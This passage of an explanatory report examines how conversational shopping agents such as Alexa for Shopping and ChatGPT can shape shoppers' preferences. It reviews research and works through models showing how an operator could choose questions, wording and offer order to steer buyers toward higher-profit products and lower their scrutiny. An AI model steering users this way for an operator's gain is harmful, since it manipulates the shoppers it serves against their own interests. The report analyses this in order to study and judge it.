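# How conversational shopping agents shape consumer preferences, and when steering becomes manipulation

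## What a conversational shopping agent does and why preferences can move

A conversational shopping agent is an AI system that helps a person choose or buy products through conversation. The shopper describes a need, and the agent asks about things like budget and intended use, then presents a few products with reasons for each. Some agents also place the order. The operator is the business that deploys the agent and writes its instructions, usually a retailer such as Amazon or a chatbot company such as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

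People have long bought things on the advice of someone with a stake in the sale. *Double Agents*, a research brief in MIT Sloan Management Review, compared an earlier generation of recommendation software to a sales clerk. Shoppers know that a clerk may be biased but still value the advice because it saves them time and trouble. The "double agents" are programs that help the buyer choose while also acting for the seller.

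A conversational shopping agent influences a decision earlier than a list of search results does, because it takes part while the shopper is still working out what they want. Steering is any design of questions, order or wording that makes one choice more likely, whatever its purpose. It includes questions that help someone find headphones that fit, as well as questions a retailer picked because the answers tend to favour the pair with the higher margin. Some steering is manipulation, meaning influence that is wrongful because of how it works on a person's decision, though philosophers and lawmakers disagree about where manipulation begins.

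### The agents in use in late 2026

Amazon publishes the most detailed usage figures. It launched its Rufus assistant in 2024 and merged it with its voice assistant, Alexa+, in May 2026 to make Alexa for Shopping. Amazon said over 300 million customers used Rufus in 2025. For the twelve months to October 2026, it reported more than 400 million customers for Alexa for Shopping, with interactions up 570% on the year before, as Constantin wrote in *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse* (2026). These counts probably include many people who never asked for advice, because the assistant also answers questions about where a parcel is, and since May 2026 the main search bar in Amazon's app has been able to recognise questions and pass them to it.

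ChatGPT has a larger audience, but only some of those people use it to shop. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) puts its weekly reach at 1.2 billion people across all uses. For shopping, OpenAI's *Introducing shopping research in ChatGPT* (2025) gives only a rough figure of "hundreds of millions" of people who use the chatbot to find, understand and compare products. The announcement introduced a mode that asks the shopper questions, searches the web for several minutes and returns a buyer's guide. ChatGPT also carries advertising. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that the ad programme covers 89 countries and had reached an annualised revenue of $1 billion by the end of August.

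Google is building shopping into search. It has announced a Universal Commerce Protocol, a standard for exchanges between AI interfaces, merchants and payment providers (Guo, Xu and Zhang, *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*, 2026). Ads already run in its AI-written search summaries and its conversational AI Mode (Southern, *Ads In Google AI Answers Concentrate In Apparel & Electronics*, 2026). Meta's assistant, Muse, can research products across many shops and buy them once the user approves. Amazon blocked Muse from its store in September 2026 (Herrera, *Amazon CEO says shopping agents like Meta's Muse 'not great'*, 2026). Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts that few customers yet shop through outside agents and that he expects Alexa for Shopping to be the main agent people use to buy from Amazon.

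### One purchase from request to payment

A shopper who wants wireless headphones for a train commute may start the conversation from a prompt that an advertiser paid for. Amazon sells sponsored prompts, which appear in search results and on product pages. Tapping one opens a conversation with Alexa for Shopping about the advertised product or brand.

The agent then asks clarifying questions to learn what the shopper wants before it recommends anything. ChatGPT's shopping research asks about budget, who the item is for and which features matter. The operator controls this step through written instructions. *RealWorldShop* (2026), a benchmark for shopping agents, includes instructions to clarify hidden needs, record hard constraints, soft preferences and rejected products, and recommend only when the evidence supports it. An operator could add a line specifying which features to ask about,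 and shoppers would not see it. Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, uses simulated purchases to study how a commercial incentive can change the recommendation by changing which questions the agent asks, even when the incentive plays no direct part in the final ranking.

The agent then retrieves candidates. A retailer's agent starts from the retailer's own catalogue. ChatGPT's reads shopping sites across the web, and merchants can go through an allowlisting process to make sure they are eligible. Southern reported in *ChatGPT Shopping Results Lean Hard On Product Feeds* (2026) that ChatGPT also draws a growing share of its picks from sources supplied by merchants' product feeds. Because sellers write much of what the agent reads, they can influence its choices before it recommends anything to a shopper. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) examines cues of scarcity,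 authority and popularity that sellers can place in front of AI shoppers. It cites an earlier test, ABxLab, in which changes to prices, ratings, product order and short persuasive texts produced large and predictable shifts in what language models chose.

Ranking cuts the candidates down to a shortlist, the few products the shopper sees. Money can affect what the shopper sees most directly at this step, because an operator can move up a sponsored product, one it is paid to promote or otherwise gains from promoting. On Amazon, advertisers' existing campaigns are automatically eligible to appear in conversations with Alexa for Shopping.

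OpenAI describes the results of shopping research as organic and selects its ads with a separate system. According to EconoTimes, that system converts the conversation's context into search queries and numerical representations, looks for matching ads, and uses a language model to nominate candidates. Osmundson adds in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026) that the system interprets what the user wants across several turns and runs auctions. So a shopper's answer to a clarifying question can affect which ad they see, even when no advertiser has influenced the recommendations.

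Once the shortlist is settled, the agent describes each product. The operator can set a tone in its instructions, but the model's developer has already shaped how the model writes and what it treats as a good recommendation. OpenAI is both developer and operator. It used reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for better outputs, to train a small version of GPT-5 for shopping. It then evaluated the result partly by the share of recommended products that met the user's stated requirements. This measure is sensible, but it takes the requirements as given, so an agent could score perfectly even if its own questions had led the shopper to state them. Advertisers may also gain more direct influence over product descriptions. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents, which users can talk to after clicking a business's ad.

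Guo and colleagues distinguish assistance, where the agent offers a shortlist and the shopper picks, from delegation, where the agent picks and the shopper only approves. Under assistance, shoppers do much of the final comparison away from the agent. *Straight to the Product* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026) linked people's conversations with AI assistants to their later browsing at twenty large online retailers. Among shoppers who had not visited the store in the previous seven days, the number who viewed the recommended product within a day rose from 0.02 to 2.07 per 100 answers. Most of these people did not click through from the assistant. After answers that recommended something, 89% of visits showed no sign of the assistant's link, and 54% followed a web search. Both researchers work for Scrunch AI, which has a commercial interest in how brands appear in AI answers. Their figures measure visits,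 which could come from shoppers whose minds the assistant changed or from shoppers who already leaned towards that product.

Only some agents handle the last step, payment. When it launched, ChatGPT's shopping research sent buyers to the retailer's site. Alexa for Shopping can buy an item automatically when its price falls to a set level, and its Buy for Me feature completes purchases at other retailers with the customer's stored address and card. An agent that handles payment removes a pause in which the shopper might have looked elsewhere.

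### What each party gains

A retailer that operates an agent gains sales, and Amazon's figures are encouraging. In 2025 Amazon reported that customers who used Rufus while shopping were over 60% more likely to buy something on that trip. Amazon's Andy Jassy said in October 2026 that US customers who use Alexa for Shopping spend 50% more per order than those who don't. Neither figure shows that the agent caused the spending. People who ask an assistant about laptops are presumably closer to buying one than people who are idly scrolling. Shoppers may also ask about expensive products like laptops more often than cheap ones like batteries, which would raise the average order among people who use the agent.

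An advertiser can enter the conversation just after the shopper has explained what they need. Amazon Ads' *Agentic shopping is here. What does that mean for advertisers?* (2026) gives the example of a customer who reveals intent, context and preference by asking Alexa for the best lamp for a child's room. It also reports that nearly 20% of shoppers who interact with a sponsored prompt continue the conversation about that brand, and that adding prompts to one type of brand ad raises conversions by 6%. Amazon chose these figures for a document meant to sell advertising.

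A developer that only licenses its model to a retailer has little stake in any single sale. It gains when people keep using the model, so it has a reason to train for answers that users like. A developer that also runs the agent and sells the ads, as OpenAI and Amazon do, has all of these interests.

How an operator earns its money may affect how many questions its agent asks. Guo and colleagues summarise a theoretical model by Kumar and co-authors in which a platform that aims to maximise completed sales can do best by asking few questions. A platform that earns commission can do better by asking more, because fuller knowledge of shoppers' preferences raises the prices that sellers charge. In the model, those higher prices can cancel what shoppers gain from a better match, so an agent that asks more questions doesn't necessarily leave them better off.

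### Why preferences can move during a purchase

All this matters more because shoppers often don't know exactly what they want. The psychologist Paul Slovic's 1995 article, *The Construction of Preference*, sets out evidence that people often form preferences when asked about them, whereas many traditional models of consumer choice assume, roughly, that tastes are already settled and a good question reveals them. In the best-known experiments, which Slovic ran with Sarah Lichtenstein, people compared two gambles. Many chose the one with a high chance of a modest prize, yet put a higher price on the one with a small chance of a large prize. No single fixed ranking can explain both answers, so the way the questions were asked must have affected them.

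In 1998 the consumer researchers James Bettman, Mary Frances Luce and John Payne applied the idea to shopping. People have limited capacity to process information and often have several goals at once, so they tend to work out what they prefer as they choose, using whatever method suits the task. This is called preference construction, as opposed to retrieving a preference they already hold. A headphone buyer may have a firm price limit and a firm dislike of one brand, but no view on how many hours of battery life to give up for better sound. They form that view while choosing, based on what the shop or agent presents.

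In *Agents to the Rescue?*, West, Ariely and colleagues (1999) applied this idea to shopping software when hardly any existed. Borrowing a comparison from Payne, Bettman and David Schkade, they wrote that measuring a constructed preference is closer to architecture than to archaeology. They described experiments in which the setting of a choice helped shape people's preferences. Mandel and Johnson changed only the background wallpaper of a web shop, which changed how much product attributes mattered to people and what they chose. Lynch and Ariely built online wine stores that made either price or quality information easier to use. When quality was easy to look up, shoppers gave it more weight and became less sensitive to price.

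The wine study also found that when participants later received the wines they had bought, they reported being happier with those from the store with easy access to quality information. That store had shifted what they weighed, but their greater satisfaction makes it harder to treat the shift as suspect. They may have discovered a taste they already had. Researchers often can't tell from the purchase alone whether a preference was discovered or constructed, which is why measuring satisfaction later is so useful.

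Some preferences, though, are stable, including most of those behind a weekly shop. People who know a category well and have bought in it many times usually have settled views, so someone who tells Alexa to add the regular dog treats to the cart isn't constructing a preference. Requirements set by something fixed, like an allergy or the shape of a socket, are stable too. For these reasons, West and colleagues recommended inferring tastes from choices for people with practice in the category, and using ratings for people who are new to it or are buying something novel or a durable product they seldom replace. Ratings take more effort but also teach buyers about the features and about their own preferences. Headphones are a seldom-replaced durable for most people, so ratings would usually suit headphone buyers better.

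Purchase history is also a poor guide to a customer's tastes, even when those tastes are stable. The video chain Blockbuster once tested a system that recommended films based on a customer's past rentals. The system did not ask whether the customer had liked those rentals, and it could not distinguish between family members who shared a card. Customers did not like the system, and Blockbuster withdrew it.

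### A simple model and two pairs of headphones

A standard way to write down a shopper's judgement is the weighted sum:

U(i) = Σₖ wₖ · xᵢₖ

Here U(i) is the overall value of product i, xᵢₖ is the product's score on attribute k, and wₖ is the attribute weight, which expresses how much that attribute counts for this shopper. The weights add up to 1. Take two pairs of headphones with scores out of 10, where a higher price score means a cheaper product:

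| | Sound | Battery | Price | Value with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headphones A | 9 | 5 | 4 | 6.0 |
| Headphones B | 6 | 8 | 8 | 7.33 |

With equal weights, B wins comfortably. But A is three points better on sound, three worse on battery and four worse on price, so A wins whenever 3 · w(sound) is greater than 3 · w(battery) + 4 · w(price). If battery and price split the remaining weight evenly, A wins once sound has about 54% of the total, without any change to either product.

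An agent's questions can change how much weight a shopper gives each product feature. An agent that asks only about sound, for example, may lead the shopper to give sound more weight than they would have otherwise. If the shopper's weights are stable, questions can't change preferences in this way.

The order of the products works differently, by affecting which ones the shopper inspects. The formula can only compare products the shopper looks at, so if the agent lists A first and the shopper reads no further, B's 7.33 doesn't count, however firm the shopper's preferences are. Bellman, Johnson and colleagues (2004), in *Designing Marketplaces of the Artificial*, cite tracking data showing that a typical household looked at only 1.1 sites for books, 1.2 for music and 1.8 for travel, although searching had become very easy. These figures are old and count shops rather than products, but they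 give some reason to doubt that shoppers will look far beyond an agent's list.

Tone affects the scores as the shopper perceives them. A warm description of A's "all-day" battery may raise its battery score from 5 to 6 in the shopper's mind. At equal weights B would still be well ahead, since it leads by four points in total. But with half the weight on sound and a quarter on each of the others, B leads only by 7.0 to 6.75, and the extra battery point brings the two level. The change in weights and the warm description can together erase a lead that neither would erase alone.

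The two are not fully separate. In Guo and colleagues' model, shoppers give extra weight to whichever attribute stands out among the products shown together, so changing the shortlist also changes the weights. Some simulated shoppers bought the best product when the alternative was a cheap, poor one. When an assistant showed them the best product next to a middling one instead, they switched to the middling one. The best product had become cheaper, but its price stood out more in the new comparison. These shoppers lost more in quality than they saved in price.

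## How the questions an agent asks change what a shopper weighs

An agent can change a shopper's attribute weights before it shows any products. In the earlier headphones example, B leads A by 7.33 to 6.0 with equal weights. If a few questions about sound move the weights to 0.6 for sound and 0.2 each for battery and price, A scores 0.6 · 9 + 0.2 · 5 + 0.2 · 4 = 7.2, and B scores 0.6 · 6 + 0.2 · 8 + 0.2 · 8 = 6.8. The shopper now prefers A, although the agent has made no claim about either product.

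Whoever designs the questions decides which attribute to ask about, how to word the question, which answers to offer and when to ask. "How much noise cancelling do you need?" implies that the shopper needs some, whereas "How much does sound quality matter to you?" only names an attribute. If the ready-made answers are "good", "very good" and "studio quality", shoppers can't easily say that they don't mind. They may also answer differently if asked before thinking about a budget rather than after. Researchers have good evidence on the choice of attribute, but much less on wording, answer options and timing.

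A shopper's answers also rule out some products, so an agent's questions can determine what the shopper buys even when they don't change how much each feature matters to the shopper.

### Which attribute the agent asks about

In the main experiment, from 2003, the marketing researchers Gerald Häubl and Kyle Murray had people shop for a backpacking tent in an experimental online store. A recommendation agent, which was closer to a web form than to a chatbot, asked one group how important weight and warranty were to them and asked the other group about durability and the fabric of the outer sheet. It then ranked the tents by how well they matched each shopper's answers. Both groups could look at every tent in the store.

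Most people chose tents that did well on the attributes the agent had asked about. This is the inclusion effect, in which shoppers give an attribute more weight because the agent asked about it. The effect was strongest when shoppers had to make trade-offs, such as when more durable tents were also heavier. In that market, the vast majority chose a tent that was better on the attributes the agent had asked about. Bellman and colleagues note in their review that this happened even with attributes that would ordinarily seem trivial. Häubl and Murray found no effect when the lighter tents were also more durable.

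The participants then chose between pairs of tents without the agent. Those whose preferences it had affected showed a 48% greater preference for the attributes it had asked about than for the ones it had left out. They no longer saw the sorted list, so list order alone can't explain the effect. But the 48% excludes shoppers the agent hadn't affected, and some of those it includes presumably cared about the attributes anyway. The participants also made these choices after a single shopping trip in the same experiment, so the choices are weak evidence of what people would buy a month later.

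One of the three explanations Häubl and Murray considered is priming. A question about durability brings durability to mind, and the shopper then uses whatever comes to mind most easily. The wallpaper experiments worked this way. Priming usually fades quickly and depends on people not noticing it, although a preference can outlast the prime if the shopper reflects on it.

Another is the format of the list. The agent sorted the tents by the attributes it had asked about, which made those attributes easier to compare. Bellman and colleagues describe an experiment by Lohse and Johnson in which people who could sort products by an attribute, such as the fat content of cereal, gave that attribute more weight.

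The remaining explanation is that shoppers take the question as a hint. People generally assume that the other party in a conversation is trying to be relevant, a principle the philosopher Paul Grice set out in 1975. A shop should know what tent buyers care about, so if its agent asks about durability, a shopper can infer that durability probably matters. Shoppers who are unsure of their own preferences may then adopt what they think other buyers prefer.

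Häubl and Murray favoured the hint explanation because they thought priming and format could not explain why the effect disappeared when there were no trade-offs between attributes. That argument looks weak. If tents that are good on one attribute tend to be good on the others, a change in weights will rarely change which tent ranks first, whatever caused the change. So priming and format would also have had little effect on choices in that market.

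Another part of the experiment supports the hint explanation better. The instructions gave shoppers one of three reasons for the agent's choice of attributes. Shoppers told that other buyers considered the attributes important searched for 63 seconds on average and looked at 7.8 tents. Those told that the attributes were selected at random searched for 82 seconds and looked at 9.0 tents, and those told that other buyers considered them unimportant searched for 84 seconds and looked at 9.6. So shoppers did care why the agent was asking, although these figures measure how much they searched rather than how much weight they gave each attribute.

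How to undo the effect depends on what causes it. Shoppers who took a question as a hint can discard the hint once they learn that the retailer chose the questions to increase its margins. Priming works without their noticing, so learning this might not help them much. People also tend to be overconfident that they can correct for a biased adviser.

No agent can ask about every attribute, and designers of the older agents tended to pick those that every product shared and that they could express as numbers. A headphone catalogue, for example, lists battery life in hours but probably has no figure for how comfortable the headphones are after three hours.

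In an experiment reported in *When Electronic Recommendation Agents Backfire* (Lajos, Chattopadhyay and Sengupta, 2008), people who used an agent became less satisfied with their choice over the following one to two weeks. Their attitudes also became less favorable, and their purchase intentions fell. The agent had led them to give too much weight to practical attributes and too little to those that make a product enjoyable.

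In the online wine stores, by contrast, shoppers who gave more weight to quality were happier with their wine later. So a shift in weights can help or hurt shoppers, depending on whether it moves them towards what they will enjoy once they own the product. The agents that Lajos and colleagues studied also rated and ranked products, so the questions may not have caused the whole effect. A modern agent might avoid the problem by asking how headphones should feel, but only if its operator wants it to ask.

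### Wording and answer options

A question can contain an assumption that the shopper accepts by answering. Someone who replies "on the train" to "Where will you use the noise cancelling most?" has in effect agreed to buy headphones with noise cancelling, and the agent may then drop every pair without it. If shoppers read questions as hints, this question should be a stronger hint than a neutral one about whether noise cancelling matters, though the tent experiment did not test wording.

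An agent can also word the same trade-off as a gain or a loss. People often weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size. Suppose, for illustration, that losses count double and a shopper has the sound-heavy weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2.

An agent might ask, "Would you give up some sound quality for a longer battery life and a lower price?" This question makes A the starting point. Moving to B gains 0.2 · 3 + 0.2 · 4 = 1.4 points on battery and price but loses 0.6 · 3 = 1.8 on sound. The loss counts double, as 3.6, so the shopper stays with A. If the agent instead asks, "Would you pay more and charge them more often to get better sound?", the shopper starts from B. Moving to A gains 1.8 on sound but loses 1.4 on battery and price, which counts as 2.8, so the shopper stays with B.

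The weights are the same in both conversations. But if the shopper weights sound, battery and price equally, B wins whichever way the agent asks, because its combined gain of 2.33 on battery and price exceeds its loss on sound, which is 2.0 even after doubling. This kind of wording should therefore most affect shoppers who are close to undecided.

There is recent evidence that such effects also occur in conversation with a chatbot. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (Pilli and Nallur, 2026), a chatbot gave 1,648 people classic decision problems. One problem gave the distance to a restaurant in either miles or minutes. Others either presented one option as the existing arrangement or presented all the options neutrally. People showed both a framing effect, where the description changes the choice, and a status quo bias, where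 they favour the existing option.

The chatbot also asked about preferences before each problem. Some people got simple yes-or-no questions, such as whether they liked pop music. Others had to compare musicians whose fees and ratings were described relative to one another, and then remember the details. The harder questions increased reported mental effort and strengthened some of the biases. This suggests that tiring questions can affect a later choice even if they are unrelated to it.

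However, Pilli and Nallur varied the wording of the decision itself, not of a clarifying question that came before it. It is reasonable to expect a slanted clarifying question to work in a similar way, but their experiment doesn't show that it does. Their hard questions were also more taxing than most questions a shopper would put up with.

Ready-made answers can steer people too. Bellman and colleagues describe a study in which people saw a box marked "Do NOT send me emails". Leaving it unticked counted as consent to marketing emails, so the wording and the default worked together, and nearly 100% of people consented. A shopping agent could use the same design by adding a protection plan to the order and asking the shopper to object if they don't want it. The researchers recommended replacing the box with two unticked buttons, one for each answer, but this did not significantly reduce participation.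 So we can't tell from the study how much of the consent came from the default.

The answers an agent offers can also convey information, as its questions can. Suppose an agent asks a headphone shopper about budget and offers "under £100", "£100 to £200" and "over £200". A shopper with no fixed budget may take the middle band as the normal price. Bands of "under £40", "£40 to £80" and "over £80" would suggest a lower one. Either way, the agent can then filter the catalogue by a budget that the shopper appears to have stated freely.

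Shoppers who can recognise their own answers in a recommendation have some way to check it. *The Effect of Measurement Task Transparency on Preference Construction* (Kramer, 2007) studied how easily people could identify the preferences they had expressed when a company measured them. For example, this is easy when people are asked to rate the importance of battery life, but harder when the company infers its importance from their choices between products. Novices who could easily identify their stated preferences were more likely to choose the recommendation that best matched those preferences. The study did not find this effect among experts.

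Kramer concluded that people get the most from a personalised offer only if they understand how their preferences were constructed. That seems right when the stated preference is a good guide to what the person will like. But if the agent's question produced the preference, transparency may make things worse, because shoppers who see that the agent has recommended exactly what they asked for have less reason to wonder why they asked for it.

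### When the question comes

People tend to remember the beginning and end of a list better than the middle. In *Persuasive Recommendation*, Felfernig, Friedrich and colleagues (2007) tested whether this memory effect could give some product attributes more weight than others. They showed 72 students a series of slides about tents and another about digital cameras. Each slide had one sentence about one attribute and stayed up for 15 seconds. The students then listed the attributes they remembered and rated how important each would be in a real purchase.

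For tents, participants recalled the first pair of attributes 80% of the time and the last pair 72% of the time, significantly more often than those in between. They also rated attributes at the beginning and end as more important. The effect was larger at the beginning, where position accounted for about 16% of the variation in ratings, compared with 6% at the end.

The results for cameras were less clear. Students mostly rated familiar attributes as important wherever these appeared, but they rated additional lenses as more important when these came first. The slides contained statements rather than questions, so they only approximate a conversation with an agent.

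The follow-up study used a working tent recommender and collected 650 valid sessions. The recommender asked about ten attributes in one of three orders, then showed everyone the same four tents. The tents had roughly equal overall value, based on the importance ratings from the slides, but some were designed to be best on the attributes that came first and last in one of the orders. Shoppers did not pick those tents more often after the matching order (p = .65), as they should have if a question's position changed how much its attribute weighed in their choice.

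Felfernig and colleagues left the conflict between their two studies unresolved. The results probably differed partly because shoppers in the second study saw all the attributes again on a comparison page, so they didn't need to rely on remembering the questions. The order of attributes on that page did affect which tent they chose. One tent was also better on the two attributes that people considered most important, and shoppers chose it most often in every version, so question order was less able to change the result.

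The result is compatible with the inclusion effect, because this recommender asked about all ten attributes every time, while Häubl and Murray's agent left some out. Together, the experiments suggest that a designer can shift a shopper's weights more by omitting a question than by changing when it is asked. Order may matter more in a chat that describes each product in two sentences and never lists all the attributes side by side, but these studies didn't test that.

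The timing of a question also affects how reliable the answer is. *Self-Reflection and Articulated Consumer Preferences*, an article on customer research for product development, compares structured measurement with open conversation. It suggests that conversation may fail to capture accurate and lasting preferences unless people first do tasks that make them reflect on what they want. A shopping agent usually starts asking without this step, so it may record a preference that the shopper has only just made up.

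An agent might help by first giving the shopper something to think about, such as a few different products and how each would suit their commute. But reflection takes effort, and in Pilli and Nallur's experiment the more demanding questions strengthened some biases. The agent would have to get people to think about the purchase without tiring them.

### How a helpful agent chooses its questions, and how a seller could use the same method

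An agent designed purely to help still has to decide whether a question is worth the shopper's time. It can do this by estimating the value of information, which is how much better its recommendation is likely to be once it knows the answer. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for language-model agents based on this idea.

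The agent starts with several guesses about what the user wants and gives each a weight according to how well it fits the conversation so far. It then simulates how the user would answer a possible question under each guess. After each simulated answer, it updates its guesses and estimates how good its best action would be. It asks the question only if:

average value of acting after the answer − cost of asking and answering > value of acting now

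Suppose an agent has only the two pairs of headphones to recommend, and thinks that a shopper is equally likely to have sound-heavy weights or equal weights:

| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Shopper with sound-heavy weights | 7.2 | 6.8 |
| Shopper with equal weights | 6.0 | 7.33 |
| Average of the two | 6.6 | 7.07 |

If the agent doesn't ask how much sound matters, it should recommend B, which has an average value of 7.07. If it asks and gets an accurate answer, it can recommend A to the first kind of shopper and B to the second, which raises the average to (7.2 + 7.33) / 2, or about 7.27. Asking adds about 0.20 points, so the agent should ask if the effort of answering takes away less than that.

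If an agent would recommend the same headphones whether a shopper commutes by train or bus, asking which they take has no value for this purchase, even though the answer might reveal more about their life. This is why Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prefer value of information to methods that only try to reduce uncertainty. On a benchmark of household tasks, their method satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences, against 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. The users were simulated and the tasks did not involve shopping, so the results show that the method is efficient, but not that real shoppers would be better off.

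The method assumes that the agent and the user share one measure of success, and that the user's intent is fixed from the start, so a question can reveal it but not change it. However, a commercial operator may not want its agent to share the user's measure of success, and the inclusion effect is evidence that intent isn't fixed.

Suppose the operator earns £20 on A and £10 on B, and every shopper buys whichever pair scores higher by their own weights. If the two kinds of shopper are equally common, the operator earns £15 per sale on average. If asking about sound leads some shoppers to care more about it, so that 70% end up weighting sound heavily and buying A, the average rises to 0.7 · £20 + 0.3 · £10 = £17. If asking about battery life cut that share to 30%, the average would fall to £13. An agent that maximised profit would therefore ask about sound and not about battery life.

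It could use the same procedure, simulating answers and comparing what would follow, but with a different measure of success. *Double Agents* makes a similar distinction between older decision aids: a drug-interaction reference for pharmacists had no stake in what its users did next, while a car adviser run by General Motors did. In the headphones example, the profit also comes from changing the shopper rather than from learning about them, since the operator would earn the extra £2 even if it threw the answers away.

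It's harder to say what the shopper has lost. Someone who started with equal weights and bought A after the question about sound is worse off by their original weights, with 6.0 points instead of 7.33, but better off by their new ones, with 7.2 instead of 6.8. Asking them a few weeks later how satisfied they are would help to decide which weights better reflect what they want.

If a developer scores an agent using the weights shoppers end up with, even an agent built only to help could raise its score by changing those weights. In this example, the agent would score slightly higher if every shopper had equal weights, because B would then score 7.33, while the best option for shoppers who weight sound heavily scores only 7.2.

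### Shoppers check less after answering questions

Clarifying questions can also change how carefully people read the recommendation that follows. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is That Clear?* with 180 people, half of whom answered two questions before getting a recommendation. Each person worked through three everyday decisions from a set of six, such as choosing earbuds for cycling, buying a car or getting a smart lock installed. Each decision had three firm requirements, which stayed on the screen. Of the three recommendations each person received, one met all of its requirements and the other two each broke one.

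Each question presented two options fairly, giving a benefit and a downside of each, and had no correct answer. For the smart lock, the assistant might ask whether the person wanted to install it themselves or have someone else do it.

| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reviewing the recommendation | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Accepted a correct recommendation unchanged | 61% | 76% |
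| Accepted a faulty recommendation unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Left the faulty paragraph unchanged | 57% | 66% (difference not significant) |
| Named the fault when requesting changes | 38% | 30% (difference not significant) |

Review time fell by 0.54 standard deviations, a moderate effect. The share of all recommendations, correct and faulty, that people accepted unchanged rose from 46% to 60%, or 0.38 standard deviations. People who had answered questions also felt better understood and were more satisfied. They reported less need to double-check (5.1 out of 7, compared with 5.7) and felt they had fewer requirements to keep track of.

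Some of the extra acceptance may have come from people liking their recommendation more, rather than from carelessness. The assistant tailored its recommendation to people's answers, whereas people who got no questions received options picked at random. They had more to object to, and asked for changes on grounds of taste in 19% of cases, compared with 11% among people who answered questions. Those who answered may have accepted a faulty recommendation because they liked the rest of it, which would help explain why the results for the faulty paragraph itself were weaker. The experiment can't separate the effect of being asked questions from the effect of getting a more personal recommendation, although a shopper using a real agent would usually experience both.

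People who had answered questions were also more likely to accept a faulty recommendation unchanged when the fault was in a part of the decision the assistant had asked about (60%) than when it was elsewhere (43%). They were less likely to name the fault, too (23% versus 37%). For example, someone who wanted to install the lock themselves might get a plan for doing that, but with delivery in two weeks when the lock had to be in place within one. The plan matched their answer, which may have made the missed deadline easier to overlook.

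Participants had no money at stake, and the researchers wrote the requirements for them. Someone spending £200 of their own might check more carefully. But participants could find the faults by comparing the recommendation with a list in front of them. In a pilot with 21 people, six noticed that a recommendation broke a requirement, but only one noticed a factual error. The factual error is closer to what a shopper would face if an agent made a false claim about a product.

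General trust in the assistant did not differ significantly between the groups, so an operator that surveyed customers about trust could miss the change in how they check recommendations. Zheng and colleagues asked even-handed questions, and people still spent less time on the recommendation. An operator that picked questions to favour A could benefit both because the questions would give sound more weight and because the shopper might then look less closely at what the agent recommended. Similarly, Häubl and Murray's tent shoppers looked at fewer tents and stopped searching sooner when they believed that the agent had asked about the attributes that mattered most.

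## How a series of questions can lead to a chosen product: a formal model

Even when questions leave a shopper's preferences unchanged, whoever decides how the questions divide the products has some control over which one remains. A committee's agenda can have a similar effect. In the 1970s Michael Levine and Charles Plott had a chance to shape the agenda for a meeting where their large flying club would vote on which aircraft to keep. Their article *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), which grew partly out of that meeting, reports that in some circumstances controlling only the agenda seems to be enough to control a group's decision.

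Someone who sets a committee's agenda can exploit the members' differing preferences, while an agent dealing with a single shopper can exploit the fact that the shopper doesn't yet know what is on offer. In *Controlling the Conversation*, Banchio, Liu and Perlroth (2026) work out how much an operator could influence a shopper's choice this way. They did much of the work at Google Research. They call it a theoretical exercise and don't claim that their policies would be practical from a regulatory or policy point of view. The mathematics is the same whether the operator has a public-spirited aim, such as showing people a range of good sources, or wants profit, as in the example below.

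### The model and a four-product example

The operator knows what it earns on each product but not how much the shopper would value it. At the start, the shopper doesn't know this either. Each question, such as "Wired or wireless?", divides the remaining products into groups. The shopper gets an impression of each group, which in the model is the average value of its products, and picks the group with the highest average. The agent then divides that group, and so on until the shopper picks a group with only one product.

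Suppose there are four products:

| | Product 1 | Product 2 | Product 3 | Product 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to the shopper | 5 | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| Profit to the operator | 10 | 8 | 5 | 1 |

The shopper would be happiest with product 4, which earns the operator least. If the agent opens with "Product 1, or something else?", the shopper compares 5 with the average of the other three, (3 + 2 + 9) / 3 = 4.67, and takes product 1. Every other opening offer leads to product 4:

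| First offer | Its value | Average of the rest | What the shopper buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product 1 | 5 | 4.67 | Product 1 |
| Product 2 | 3 | 5.33 | Product 4 |
| Product 3 | 2 | 5.67 | Product 4 |
| Product 4 | 9 | 3.33 | Product 4 |

Questions that split the products more evenly don't help the operator here. Asked "Products 1 and 2, or products 3 and 4?", the shopper compares 4 with 5.5 and ends up buying product 4. Of the fourteen ways to divide four products into groups, only "Product 1, or something else?" leads the shopper to buy product 1.

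Banchio and colleagues call a question of this form a recommendation, because it compares one product with everything else. They prove that in the basic model the operator never needs any other kind of question. The operator can therefore steer this shopper best by naming products one at a time, rather than by asking a series of questions about features.

### Which products the operator can sell

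The operator can't sell this shopper product 2 or product 3, however it arranges its questions. It can sell only products whose value to the shopper is at least the overall average, which here is 19 / 4 = 4.75.

The final product's value must be at least as high as the average value of the products at the start. When the agent divides a group, the group's average lies between the averages of its parts, so at least one part has an average as high as the whole group's. The shopper picks the part with the highest average, so the average of the remaining products can stay the same or rise after each question, but it can't fall. When only one product is left, the average is that product's value.

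The reverse also holds. If a product is worth at least the overall average, the average of the others can't be higher than the overall average. The agent can therefore sell that product by asking the shopper to choose between it and the rest as a group. The model assumes that shoppers break ties in the operator's favour.

This gives the shopper a low floor, since the overall average is what someone would get on average by picking a product at random. The floor also depends on what is in the catalogue. If the operator added three products that were worthless to this shopper, the average would drop to about 2.7 and the operator could then sell product 2. If the shopper knew enough to rule out products 2 and 3 before asking, the average would rise to 7 and the operator could sell only product 4.

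### Why a fixed order is risky for the operator

An operator that knew this shopper's values would offer product 1 first. In the model it doesn't know them, so Banchio and colleagues judge each policy by its worst case. For each possible shopper, they divide the operator's expected profit by the profit on the best product it could have sold that shopper. They then look for the policy with the highest minimum ratio across all shoppers.

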